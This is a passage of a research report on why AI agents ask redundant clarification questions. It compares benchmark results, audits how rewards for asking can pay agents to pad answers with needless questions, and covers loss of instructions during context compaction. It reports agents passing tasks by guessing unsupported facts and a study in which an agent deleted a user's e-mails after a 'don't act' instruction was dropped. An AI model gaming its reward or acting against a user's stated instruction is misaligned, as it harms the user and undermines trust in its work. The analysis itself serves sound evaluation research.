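The table shows six of the nine models on easy tasks. The last two columns cover the 23 tasks in which one fact was missing. "Supported" means the agent had obtained the information its answer depended on.

| Model | Facts requested per attempt, nothing missing | Facts requested per attempt, one missing | Passed, of 23 | Passed and supported, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
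| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2 | 1.0 | 19 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 18 | 12 |
| HY4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 18 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.0 | 0.5 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 12 | 6 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.2 | 12 | 5 |

When the models already had complete information, GPT-6 Astra requested 0.2 facts per attempt and the other eight requested about 0.0. Those zeros are rounded, since a single request in 33 tasks, such as Kimi K3's request about Grant, averages 0.03. GPT-6 Astra's figure is based on only roughly five to eight facts, requested in two to four messages.

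Adding distracting material changed the results little. The tasks with distractors still contain every needed fact, so they are a second test in which no question is necessary. Eight models again requested about 0.0 facts. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.5 at one level of distraction, but that level contains only two tasks, and the whole average comes from its question about the credit.

Most models asked too few questions. When one fact was missing, every model except GPT-6 Astra averaged between 0.2 and 0.6 requests per task, so each asked for nothing in at least about 40% of these tasks. They often passed anyway. GPT-5.5 passed 12 of the 23 tasks, but only 6 of those passes had support. GPT-6 Astra was the only model whose passes all had support, and also the only one that noticeably over-asked when nothing was missing.

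Across the nine models and all the altered easy tasks, about 144 of 635 successful attempts (22.7%) lacked this support. Xu and colleagues call these guesses. But the category also includes attempts in which the agent hadn't fully read the relevant files, so the share of successes that relied on guessing something only the user knew may be smaller.

A low count of redundant questions doesn't show that an agent can recognise them, because the agent may rarely ask anything. On hard tasks with complete information, all nine models requested about 0.0 facts, but eight of them almost never contacted the user on any hard task, even when facts were missing or conflicting.

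Thirty-three tasks are also too few to rank agents that rarely over-ask. An agent that asks no needless questions in 33 attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 9% of attempts, because an agent with that rate would get through all 33 without asking one about 5% of the time. To distinguish reliably between rates of 2% and 4%, researchers would need around 1,100 attempts per agent. Comparing agents task by task would help, since some tasks prompt more questions than others.

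### Questions about what the user has already said

The highest published figure comes from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that use a web browser. A simulated user receives a complete instruction and an invented personality, such as a retired person on a modest income, and writes the request as that person might. The request may leave out some requirements or add new ones. The agent sees only what the simulated user writes and can ask up to five questions. Nine models each worked on 74 tasks five times, once with the original instruction and once with each of four personalities, for a total of 3,330 runs.

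Of the 609 questions the models asked, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 23% were not about any requirement of the task.

The 53% figure can't be treated as the share of redundant questions, because some users had asked to review the result before the agent went ahead. About half the tasks involve an action such as sending an offer or booking a room. On these tasks, agents asked questions in 78% of the runs in which the user wanted a review, mostly to confirm, and in 16% of the runs in which the user wanted them to act. If a user writes "show me the price before you send anything", a question about the price concerns a stated requirement, but the user asked for it.

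A question can also be about a stated requirement without asking for something the user has already said. If someone asks for a cheap hotel, "What is the most you would pay?" is about the price requirement, but the user hasn't given a maximum. So at most 53% of the questions were redundant requests for the task's requirements. The 23% that concerned no requirement could include a few more redundant questions, such as ones about a personal detail the user had mentioned in passing.

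The labels add some uncertainty. Two people checked the judge's decisions about whether a user had stated a requirement and agreed with 88% and 85% of them. Cohen's kappa was only 0.47 and 0.20, because the judge marked most requirements as stated.

Two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked 280 of the 609 questions, while Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash asked nine each. Only 15% of GPT-6 Astra's 158 questions were about something the user had left out, compared with 42% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 65. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash therefore asked slightly more of these useful questions than GPT-6 Astra, even though it asked fewer than half as many questions overall.

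The runs with the original instruction are close to a complete-information condition. On action tasks of this kind, Claude Opus 5.5 asked at least one question in 27.8% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash asked none. These rates include requests for approval as well as for facts, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.2 facts per attempt in EA-Bench.

### When the prompt invites questions

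Pu and colleagues tested five models on the 285 altered tasks of LHAW. A model judge checked the attempts that contained a question for what they call over-clarification. Its labels were "redundant" for repeated questions, "unnecessary" for questions about something the task clearly states, and "excessive cost" for attempts in which the agent asks at least three questions and gains little from them.

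The "redundant" flag also covers questions about information the agent has already received. A question about a fact in the prompt could therefore trigger both of the first two flags, and adding the flags together would count some attempts twice. The published rates are for over-clarification as a whole:

| Model | Attempts with a question | Share with over-clarification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 38% |
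| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 8% |

Pu and colleagues report the flags separately only for GPT-5.2, in a chart without printed values. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 38% comes from repeated questions, questions about stated facts, or long series of questions that achieved little. The most common faults in the chart are packing several questions into one and failing to ask about a critical missing detail, which both belong to other categories.

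The choice of denominator makes the models look more alike than they are. On the tasks taken from MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. If the rates in the table hold for those tasks, over-clarification affected about 37% of all attempts by GPT-5.2 and 4% of those by Gemini 3 Flash, which raises the ratio between the two models from under five to about nine.

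The agents' instructions also encouraged them to ask questions. Pu and colleagues told them that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, that the task "may be missing critical information", and that they should ask for any missing details. This gave the agents a reason to check even what seemed clear, so the rates of redundant questions may be lower with an ordinary prompt.

Among GPT-5.2's failed attempts, 46% had signs of over-clarification, compared with about 30% of its successful ones. This difference doesn't show that needless questions cause failure, because a hard task can make an agent both ask more and fail. The flag for excessive cost also depends partly on how little the agent's performance improved.

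### Why the published rates differ so much

The figures for the two benchmarks are much closer when counted per run than as a share of questions. In PersonaCUABench, 53% of 609 questions is about 323 questions in 3,330 runs, or 0.10 per run. In iPrefBench, the results for all seven models correspond to 282 requests, of which 189 were needed and 93 (33%) were not, which is also 0.10 per attempt.

| Test | What counts | Published or implied rate | Per attempt |
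|---|---|---|---|
| EA-Bench, easy and complete tasks | Any fact requested | All requests unneeded by design | 0.2 for GPT-6 Astra, about 0.0 for eight others |
| iPrefBench | Inferable, irrelevant and repeated requests | 33% of requests | 0.10 |
| PersonaCUABench | Questions about a stated requirement | 53% of questions | 0.10 |
| LHAW, GPT-5.2 | Any sign of over-clarification | 38% of attempts with a question | 0.3 to 0.4 of attempts affected |
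| TeleMedBench, Gemini-4-Argon | A repeated question | 3.6% of consultations | 0.04 of consultations affected |

Agents in EA-Bench, iPrefBench and PersonaCUABench thus make a needless request in roughly one attempt in ten or fewer. The percentages are high because the agents ask so rarely that a few poor questions make up a large share of the total.

Some of the remaining differences arise because researchers count different things. Ning and colleagues call it redundant to ask for the name of the user's usual restaurant. Under this report's definitions, that question is inferable, because the agent has to find a pattern in past bookings. Their 93 unneeded requests include an unknown number of inferable questions, along with irrelevant ones, so fewer than 93 are redundant. Counting confirmations inflates the PersonaCUABench figure in a similar way.

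GPT-5.2's rate in LHAW is still high when counted per attempt. This is likely due in part to its prompt, and in part to the fact that every LHAW task has had something removed, so an agent that correctly asks about the gap can add a few needless questions to the same message. GPT-5.2 is also older than most of the models in the other tests. GPT-5.5 requested about 0.0 facts in EA-Bench when nothing was missing, but we can't conclude from this that OpenAI's models have improved, because the prompts and tasks differ.

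When Ning and colleagues gave their agents a separate clarification phase, the agents asked more questions, and recall and task success rose while precision fell. An agent's rate of needless questions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often it fails to ask necessary ones. A fair comparison reports both rates for the same tasks and the same prompt.

### How simulated users affect the counts

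No real users took part in any of these tests, and simulated users differ from people in ways that affect the results. *Mind the sim2real gap in user simulation for agentic tasks* (Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, 2026), as described by Li and colleagues, replaced the simulated customers in an existing benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers had been wordier and more polite than the people, and had given more complete information at the start. A fuller opening message makes some otherwise necessary questions redundant. For example, an agent that habitually asks for a delivery date would look wasteful if simulated users always mention it, even though the question would be sensible with a person who forgets.

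Seshadri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lost in simulation* that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of agents. According to Li and colleagues' summary, one problem is that simulated users can misjudge how well agents perform for speakers of some dialects. A rate of redundant questions measured with one style of simulated user may therefore not hold for people who express themselves differently.

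Simulated users may also make up their answers. Li and colleagues told theirs to reply plausibly and in character whenever the instruction didn't settle a question. As a result, 78% of the replies added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory reply had an average completion score of 0.14, against 0.29 for the other runs in which the agent asked questions. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated personalities answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent asked nothing and succeeded.

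Li and colleagues then made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting. On action tasks with the original instruction, its completion rate fell from 58% to 47%. Five of the 36 tasks went from success to failure and one from failure to success. In all five new failures, the simulated user's answer added a condition that wasn't in the instruction, such as a wrong year or a wish to exchange messages before hiring someone. A needless question can evidently do harm when the reply changes a clear task. People also invent preferences when asked, but nobody has shown that they do so as often as this simulated user.

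Other teams restrict the replies. In EA-Bench, the simulated user answers only from a prepared set of facts, and AppWorld-UL deflects questions that aren't on its list. Restricting replies keeps the task stable but makes needless questions look harmless, because the agent gets either a correct fact or a polite refusal and continues working.

Simulated users' ratings are also a poor measure of annoyance. In PersonaCUABench, simulated users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each run. Two human annotators who rated a sample of the same results gave the same score only about 37% of the time, though they came within one point nearly 80% of the time. The annotators were also judging someone else's task, and no question had interrupted their own work.

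The count of needless requests in the complete-information condition depends less on the simulated user than the other measures do. The agent makes its first request before the simulated user replies, so a bad reply can't affect whether that request counts as needless. Later requests are harder to classify, because an invented or contradictory reply may give the agent a good reason to ask again.

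## How rewards for asking produce redundant questions

Developers who want an agent to ask about missing details can reward it for asking during reinforcement learning. But a redundant question may earn as much reward as a necessary one, or more. Developers can often discover this before training by working out how much reward a redundant question would earn.

### Auditing a reward

The audit starts with a task in the complete-information condition. The developer writes out the reward formula, including every bonus, penalty and cut-off, and calculates the score for two attempts. In the first, the agent does the task without asking anything. In the second, it does the same work but also asks for a detail already in its context. Training will encourage redundant questions if the second attempt scores higher, and will do nothing to discourage them if the scores are equal.

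Suppose an agent has to order a gift, and the task file states the address. The agent receives a reward of 0.8 for the order whether or not it asks for the address, and the developers have added a bonus of 0.2 for asking a question.

| Attempt | Task score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Asks for the stated address | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If the model asks in two of four attempts, the average score is 0.9, so training makes the two attempts with questions more likely and the other two less likely. A smaller bonus might not help. Standard GRPO divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation, which gives +1 and −1 here and would give the same values with a bonus of 0.02. The size of the bonus matters only if the attempts also differ in other ways, such as how well the agent did the task.

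The obvious remedy is to replace the bonus with a flat penalty of, say, 0.1 per question. The redundant question then lowers the total from 0.8 to 0.7. But necessary questions incur the same penalty, so asking one raises the expected total only if the answer adds more than 0.1 to the expected task score. The figures in this table are also invented.

| What the agent could ask | Expected score without asking | Expected score after asking | After the cost | Training favours |
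|---|---|---|---|---|
| The address stated in the file | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Silence |
| Which of two shirts to return | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Asking |
| Which of two cards to charge, when a guess is right 95% of the time | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Guessing |
| A missing detail in a task the agent usually fails | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Guessing |

The penalty for asking suppresses the last two questions, although both are necessary. An agent that guesses the card will charge the wrong one in 5% of cases, and this lowers the task score no more than any other failure, even if the user minds it much more. The last row matters most early in training, when the agent can't yet make good use of the answers and so may stop asking before it learns to.

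A penalty of 0.03 would keep both useful questions worth asking and still make the redundant one lower the agent's reward. But in practice, task scores vary so much between attempts that a difference of 0.03 is hard to detect.

The example assumes that the redundant question doesn't affect the task score. If the agent often overlooks the address in the file, asking for it will raise the score, perhaps by more than any penalty for asking. A reward for task success alone could then teach the agent to ask instead of rereading the file.

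An agent can also raise its score by adding redundant questions to a necessary one. With a bonus of 0.2 per question, asking only the necessary question gives a total of 1.0, and adding two redundant ones raises it to 1.4.

### Training only on underspecified tasks

If every training task lacks information the agent needs, asking is always right. An agent that asks immediately then earns the same bonus for asking as one that reads its whole context first, so the bonus gives agents no reason to check. A reward based on what each question asks can still teach the agent which facts not to ask about, because even underspecified tasks state many facts. But without complete tasks, the agent gets no practice at recognising when it should ask nothing.

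Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI only on shortened bug reports, including 1,000 for reinforcement learning. CLARITI asked no questions about the matplotlib bug discussed earlier, which the team thinks is probably a by-product of penalising poor questions. But that report had also been shortened, so the case doesn't show whether CLARITI can recognise a complete report.

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to find the functions in a program that a bug report concerns, and to answer research questions by searching a collection of documents. Each task appeared 12 times with a vague prompt and once with the original prompt, which was precise and complete. Before training, the agent asked a question in 50% of the bug tasks with vague prompts. After training, it asked in 100% of them, but still rarely asked when the prompt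 was precise.

One complete task in 13 may therefore be enough to teach the difference, although Sun and colleagues did not train a comparison agent without the precise prompts. The agent could also have simply learned to ask whenever the prompt is short, since the vague bug prompts average 11 words and the precise ones 194. Testing it on long prompts that lack one fact and short prompts that lack nothing would show whether it checks for missing information.

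### Rewarding questions the user can answer

A reward for user answerability is meant to stop an agent from asking for things the user can't know. Vijayvargiya and colleagues calculate this reward as the number of answerable questions divided by the total number of questions. During training, a model judge tries to answer each question from the full bug report. Nearly everything in the shortened report is also in the full one, so the judge can answer almost any redundant question.

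Suppose one model asks four questions about details already in the shortened report. The full report answers all of them, so the model scores 4/4. Another model asks about four details missing from the shortened report, and the full report contains three of them. It scores 3/4, even though it gained three new facts and the first model gained none. The same problem arises when a simulated user has the full description and the reward counts how many questions the user answers.

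Redundant questions are also safer for the model because asking about a stated detail doesn't require predicting what the user can answer. The model doesn't have access to the full report during training, so to ask about a missing detail, it has to predict whether the user could provide it. This is difficult even for strong models. In the team's tests, GPT-5 scored 0.369 on answerability and CLARITI scored 0.373.

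Rewarding relevance can make the problem worse. Vijayvargiya and colleagues weight each question by the type of information it requests, giving the most weight to questions about errors. The judge doesn't check at this stage whether the report already contains the information. The redundant question about the build's exit code would therefore get full marks for answerability and probably the top mark for relevance. The team's complete reward addresses this by checking for redundancy first.

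### What happened when CLARITI was trained

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that after fine-tuning, but before any reinforcement learning, the model frequently asked about details already in the task description. Early in reinforcement learning, most of the question sets it generated failed the redundancy check, which means more than half the questions in each failed set were redundant. The team doesn't give an exact rate in the text.

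The team also says that without the redundancy check, the model turns stated facts into open questions, as in the exit-code example, and scores well on the rest of the reward. The formulas support this explanation, but the published comparison of training versions doesn't test it. The comparison includes the fine-tuned model, the full reward, a version without the answerability reward and one without the relevance reward, but no version without the redundancy check. We therefore don't know how many more redundant questions the model would ask without the check, or how many fewer bugs the coding agent would fix.

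The same comparison shows that a high answerability score doesn't guarantee useful questions. The fine-tuned model scored 0.382, slightly above GPT-5. Yet its questions raised the share of bugs fixed from 22.4% to only 24.2%, while GPT-5's raised it to 35.6%. Part of the reason may be that the fine-tuned model asked an average of 1.5 questions per bug and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

### Rewarding questions that need no follow-up

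In some systems, several agents share a task and pass messages to one another. AgentAsk, a module developed by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), checks each message before the next agent receives it and may ask one of the agents a question. It doesn't question users, but a reward like AgentAsk's could be used to train an agent that does.

The central part of the reward has three values:

- +1 if AgentAsk asks and no further clarification is needed
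- −1 if it asks and further clarification is needed
- 0 if it doesn't ask

A redundant question can easily earn the +1 because the other agent repeats what the context already states, and nothing remains unclear. The formula doesn't account for whether the answer was already available, and staying silent earns 0 even when it is the correct choice.

Lin and colleagues limit the frequency of questions with a penalty of −λ × max(*c* − 1, 0), where *c* is the number of questions within a recent window. The first question in the window adds no penalty. As written, the formula applies the penalty at every message, even when AgentAsk asks nothing. The next table uses an invented λ of 0.3 and gives the +1 a weight of 1.

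| Earlier questions in the window | Reward for silence | Reward for a redundant question | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each question after the first receives 0.3 less reward than silence, however many came before it. If λ is smaller than the weight of the +1, a redundant question always has a higher immediate reward than silence. If λ is larger, only the first question in each window does, even if it is redundant. The penalty can reduce the number of questions, but it applies equally to redundant and necessary ones.

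Other parts of AgentAsk may discourage redundant questions. Its fine-tuning examples include messages for which the right decision is to ask nothing, and its prompt includes an instruction not to ask for a missing detail "when the value is obvious from context". The reward also depends on the final result of the task, which penalizes questions that make that result worse but not redundant questions that leave it unchanged.

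Lin and colleagues tested the frequency penalty by training versions of AgentAsk without it. With the MasRouter system on a set of programming problems, removing the penalty raised the extra cost of using AgentAsk from 7.7% to 9.6% and lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 81.3%. Across three systems and five sets of problems, the extra cost without the penalty rose in 11 of the 15 combinations and fell in four. These results cover accuracy, delay and cost, so they don't show how many of the questions were redundant.

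One published exchange shows why the reward is hard to judge from examples. In a math problem, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and "one quarter of the remainder" on Tuesday. An agent mistakenly takes a quarter of the whole book and calculates that 50 pages are left. AgentAsk asks it whether the quarter refers to the remainder, and the agent corrects its answer to 60. The problem already answers that question, so asking the user would have been redundant. The question was useful here because the agent had misread the problem, but AgentAsk could earn the same +1 for asking an agent that had read it correctly.

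### Scoring questions by the user's effort

Sun and colleagues base part of their reward on how hard a question is to answer. A simulated user, who has the precise prompt, sorts each question into one of three classes.

| Effort | When it applies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The precise prompt contains the answer | +0.05 for the session if all questions are low-effort |
| Medium | The user thinks about it but can't answer | −0.1 per question |
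| High | The user would have to do extra work, such as inspecting code | −0.5 per question |

By this definition, a redundant question is low-effort, because a detail in the agent's prompt is normally in the precise prompt too. The classification doesn't depend on whether the agent already had the answer.

An attempt with a task score of 0.8 gets a total of 0.85 if the agent asks a redundant question. If the agent asks nothing, the total is also 0.85 if the attempt counts as one in which all questions are low-effort, and 0.80 otherwise. The description doesn't specify which applies. In either case, a redundant question never lowers the total compared with asking nothing, but asking ten adds no more than asking one because the bonus applies once per session.

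Sun and colleagues also cap the total score at 1, so an agent with a perfect task score gains nothing from the bonus, but the bonus could matter more when the agent fails. A wrong answer to a research question scores 0, and training compares eight attempts at a time. Suppose all eight fail and only one includes a redundant question. If attempts without a question earn no bonus, that one scores 0.05 and the others score 0. Because training divides by the standard deviation of the scores, it reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would reinforce a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. This is a calculation from the formula that leaves out the separate rewards for users' preferences, and Sun and colleagues don't report whether it happened.

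One of those preferences creates a stronger incentive. Some simulated users want the agent to ask at least three times, and the agent loses a full point for each time it falls short. An agent with only one necessary question would lose two points, enough to wipe out its score, unless it asked twice more, and redundant questions are an easy way to do that. This could teach the agent to ask unnecessary questions, although these users did request many questions and other simulated users penalised the agent for asking any.

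Sun and colleagues tested the bonus and the penalties in preliminary experiments:

| Reward for asking | Questions | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or penalties | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

In the experiment, adding a bonus of only 0.05 raised the number of questions by about 36%. Nearly all the extra questions were good by the team's standard, but if "good" means low-effort, some may have been redundant.

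The first row suggests that an agent can learn to ask too much without any bonus. When questions carry no penalty, even a small chance of a useful answer makes asking worthwhile. The preference for at least three questions may also have contributed to that result, but Lin and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded AgentAsk only for the final result. Its extra cost was higher than with the full reward in all 15 combinations, rising in one from 6.1% to 81.6%.

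Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with their agent and two others on real bugs. Their agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others. Participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions. Some complained that it asked too many questions, or that its questions were too general or repeated. The effort score could still rate a repeated question as low-effort.

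### Rewarding replies that change what the agent does

Another approach is to reward a question only if the reply affects the agent's behaviour. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of the action the agent chose after the reply with the probability of the same action when the reply is replaced with "No information found." The reward is the difference between the two log probabilities, averaged over the tokens (pieces of text) in the action.

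Suppose an agent asks for Grant's address and then places the order. If it had read the task file properly, the correct order might have a probability of 0.95 with the reply and 0.90 without it, so the reward would be ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05. If it had overlooked the address in the file, the probability without the reply might be only 0.30, and the reward would be about 1.15. These numbers are invented, but they show that the method gives a redundant question little reward when the agent uses its context well and much more when it doesn't.

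This kind of reward might also favour vague questions such as "Could you tell me more?", because a long reply can change the agent's next action without providing the missing detail. Kong and colleagues limit this by giving the information reward less weight when results vary more across attempts at the same task. They tested this adjustment by comparing generic questions with targeted ones, such as a request for an order number.

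| | With the adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average information reward for a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between reply length and information reward | 0.16 | 0.35 |
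| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the adjustment, generic questions earned higher rewards on average than targeted ones, and conversations grew longer. Among questions that drew replies of similar length, Kong and colleagues found that targeted questions had an advantage of 0.32 with the adjustment and a disadvantage of 0.06 without it. This is good evidence that rewarding information can encourage vague questions.

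The test doesn't measure redundancy, because it counts any question that asks for a relevant item as targeted, even if the user has already given that item. An agent that asks for the same order number twice would appear to have asked two targeted questions.

In a second, more direct analysis, Kong and colleagues labeled actions on a benchmark of customer-service tasks as good, as meaningless or as informative failures. Good actions earned an average information reward of 0.380 and meaningless ones 0.017. Repeated clarifications count as meaningless, so they may earn very little, but the class also includes invalid tool calls, empty messages and conversations that the agent ended too early. Kong and colleagues give no separate figure for repeated questions. Asking for something already in the original prompt would also count as good the first time, because the label depends on whether the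 agent repeats itself.

### Other explanations

Rewards can't explain every redundant question. The fine-tuned model that preceded CLARITI already asked many of them before reinforcement learning began. All of its fine-tuning examples contained questions, so imitation is a more likely cause.

The fine-tuned model probably didn't copy redundant questions from its training examples, since the team had generated those examples from details missing in each shortened report. But each example shows the question without the check that the report lacks the answer. A model trained on many bug reports followed by requests for software versions may learn to request versions after any bug report. This explanation is plausible but untested. The team doesn't report how often the original model, Qwen3 8B, asked redundant questions, so fine-tuning may have introduced this behavior or just failed to remove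 it.

Prompts can also produce redundant questions, as may have happened in LHAW. Vijayvargiya and colleagues told GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano to write "a limited number of targeted clarification questions" and showed them a numbered list to fill in. The prompt didn't mention the option of asking nothing, and both models averaged more than five questions per bug. A model that runs out of useful questions may fill the list with redundant ones. CLARITI's prompt asked for questions "if any", so the prompts may partly explain the differences between CLARITI and the other two models.

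Experiments that vary the reward for asking show that it affects how many questions agents ask, how vague the questions are and how burdensome they are. None of these experiments checks each question against the context. Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked for redundancy during training, but they didn't publish a run without the redundancy penalty. The claim that a badly designed reward teaches agents to ask redundant questions is therefore based mainly on the reward formulas, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

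## Finding out why an agent asked for what it had

To fix redundant questions, a developer needs to know why the agent asked them, because an agent that never opened a file needs a different repair from one that read the file and asked out of habit. Redundant questions have four likely causes, and the table shows how each would apply to Kimi K3's question about Grant's address.

| Cause | What it would mean in Grant's case |
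|---|---|
| Unread source | The agent asked before opening the task file |
| Failed retrieval | The agent had read the file but didn't find the line about Grant when it needed the address |
| Doubt | The agent found the line but treated the address as possibly unofficial or out of date |
| Pressure to ask | The agent could have used the line, but its prompt or the rewards in its training favoured asking |

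The wording of a question sometimes hints at its cause. Kimi K3 asked "which one" was Grant's address, so it had probably seen several. The task file labels the right address a "destination", which the agent may not have connected with a home address. GPT-6 Astra asked whether the credit on a bill had been "confirmed and applied", which looks more like doubt. These are guesses, because the cases Xu and colleagues published don't show what each agent had opened before it asked.

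A developer can separate the causes more reliably in five steps. These start with reading the log, which takes little effort, and end with rerunning the task with one change at a time.

### Step 1: Check what the agent had read

If the log shows that the answer was only in a file the agent hadn't opened when it asked, the cause is an unread source. If the agent had opened the file, the developer should check whether the text the tool returned contains the answer, because some tools return only the first part of a long file.

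When an agent asks a question without reading the source that contains the answer, its prompt may be the reason. An agent whose prompt urges it to request missing details may do so before looking for them, and might have read the source under a different prompt. The developer can't rule this out until step 5.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recorded when three models asked their first question, across 100 sessions per model on office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Of these first questions, 72% came between a quarter and halfway through the run, rather than at the very start.

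An agent that asks a question halfway through a task may not have opened the relevant file yet, and Gulati and colleagues don't report which files were open. They argue that an agent that asks too early may ask about something it would have found later, but they don't measure how often this happens. Their prompt also told the agents to ask for missing details, which probably raised the rates.

Reading first delays the answer if the question turns out to be necessary. In their main experiment, Gulati and colleagues stopped agents from asking and supplied the missing detail at a fixed point in the run. The table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

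| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | In the prompt from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

In the MCP-Atlas tasks, details about the goal lost most of their value by 30% of the way through the run. These runs take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action, enough time for an agent to open one or two files. Details about the input, such as where the data is, lost their value more gradually, perhaps because the agent can find some of them by exploring.

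In SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, late answers about the goal still helped a great deal. The steep drop therefore comes from one set of tasks and only 18 task-model pairs. The SWE-Bench Pro results also contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer.

### When a summary has replaced the history

In long sessions, the model may no longer have text it read earlier. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. When a session approaches this limit, the software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far and then continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary may omit the user's answer even though the session log still contains it.

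A question is still redundant if the user has already answered it but the answer is no longer in the agent's input. This counts as failed retrieval, but the agent can't recover the answer by searching its input more carefully. The developer should therefore check the exact text the model received and record these cases separately.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses in 44 real coding sessions. A language model listed 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and a model judge checked whether the next summary kept them. This judge found 19% missing, while a judge from another model family found 24.5%. By the first judge's count, the summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

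Losses accumulate because each summary builds on the last. In another test, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild a program under three rules, one of which banned internet access. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summarisation prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

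An agent can often recover a specification from its files, but an approval or preference may exist only in the conversation. After compaction, we might therefore expect more redundant questions about approvals and preferences than about facts in files. This is a prediction, since Salle and colleagues didn't count questions. Agents may also recover lost information without asking. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes coding agents that have to rediscover what an aggressive summary left out.

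Other agents act without asking for missing information or looking for it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent suggest e-mails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted e-mails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 sessions. An agent that asks few redundant questions after compaction may therefore be acting without the information it lost.

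In a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues planted instructions in long histories and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the test. In one set of histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew towards 100,000.

### Step 2: Put the question back to the agent

If the passage was in the model's input, the developer can run a *self-answer test* by restoring the saved context and adding the agent's own question, with an instruction such as "Answer from the material above and quote the passage, or reply 'not stated'." The test should include some questions that the context doesn't answer, to check whether the agent makes up answers. Repeating each question several times also helps.

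An agent that can't quote the passage has a retrieval problem. If it quotes the passage but adds that the value may be out of date, it more likely asked because it doubted the value. A correct quotation without reservations is harder to interpret, because the agent may have doubted the fact earlier, been influenced by a prompt that favours asking, or failed to look for the fact until the test directed it to.

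Answering a direct question about a fact is easier than noticing the fact unprompted, because the question identifies what to look for and the request for a quotation suggests that a passage exists. The agent had neither hint during the task. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) documents a similar gap between ability and behaviour. Models could recognise ambiguous questions, but even the models that asked for clarification the most did so for only about 5% of them.

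A wrong answer to a direct question is stronger evidence. *Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested four open voice models on details from earlier in conversations of about ten turns. A model judge scored the replies on a five-point scale. GLM-4-Voice averaged 1.94 on details the user had mentioned, while a related text model given the conversation as text scored 4.30. Errors in producing speech explain little of the gap, because GLM-4-Voice's written replies scored only 2.04. These are small models from around 2024, so their scores don't show how well current agents would do.

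Kim and colleagues had a language model write their questions. No published study appears to have run the self-answer test on redundant questions that agents asked while working, so we don't know how many the agents could have answered themselves.

### Step 3: Move the fact or shorten the context

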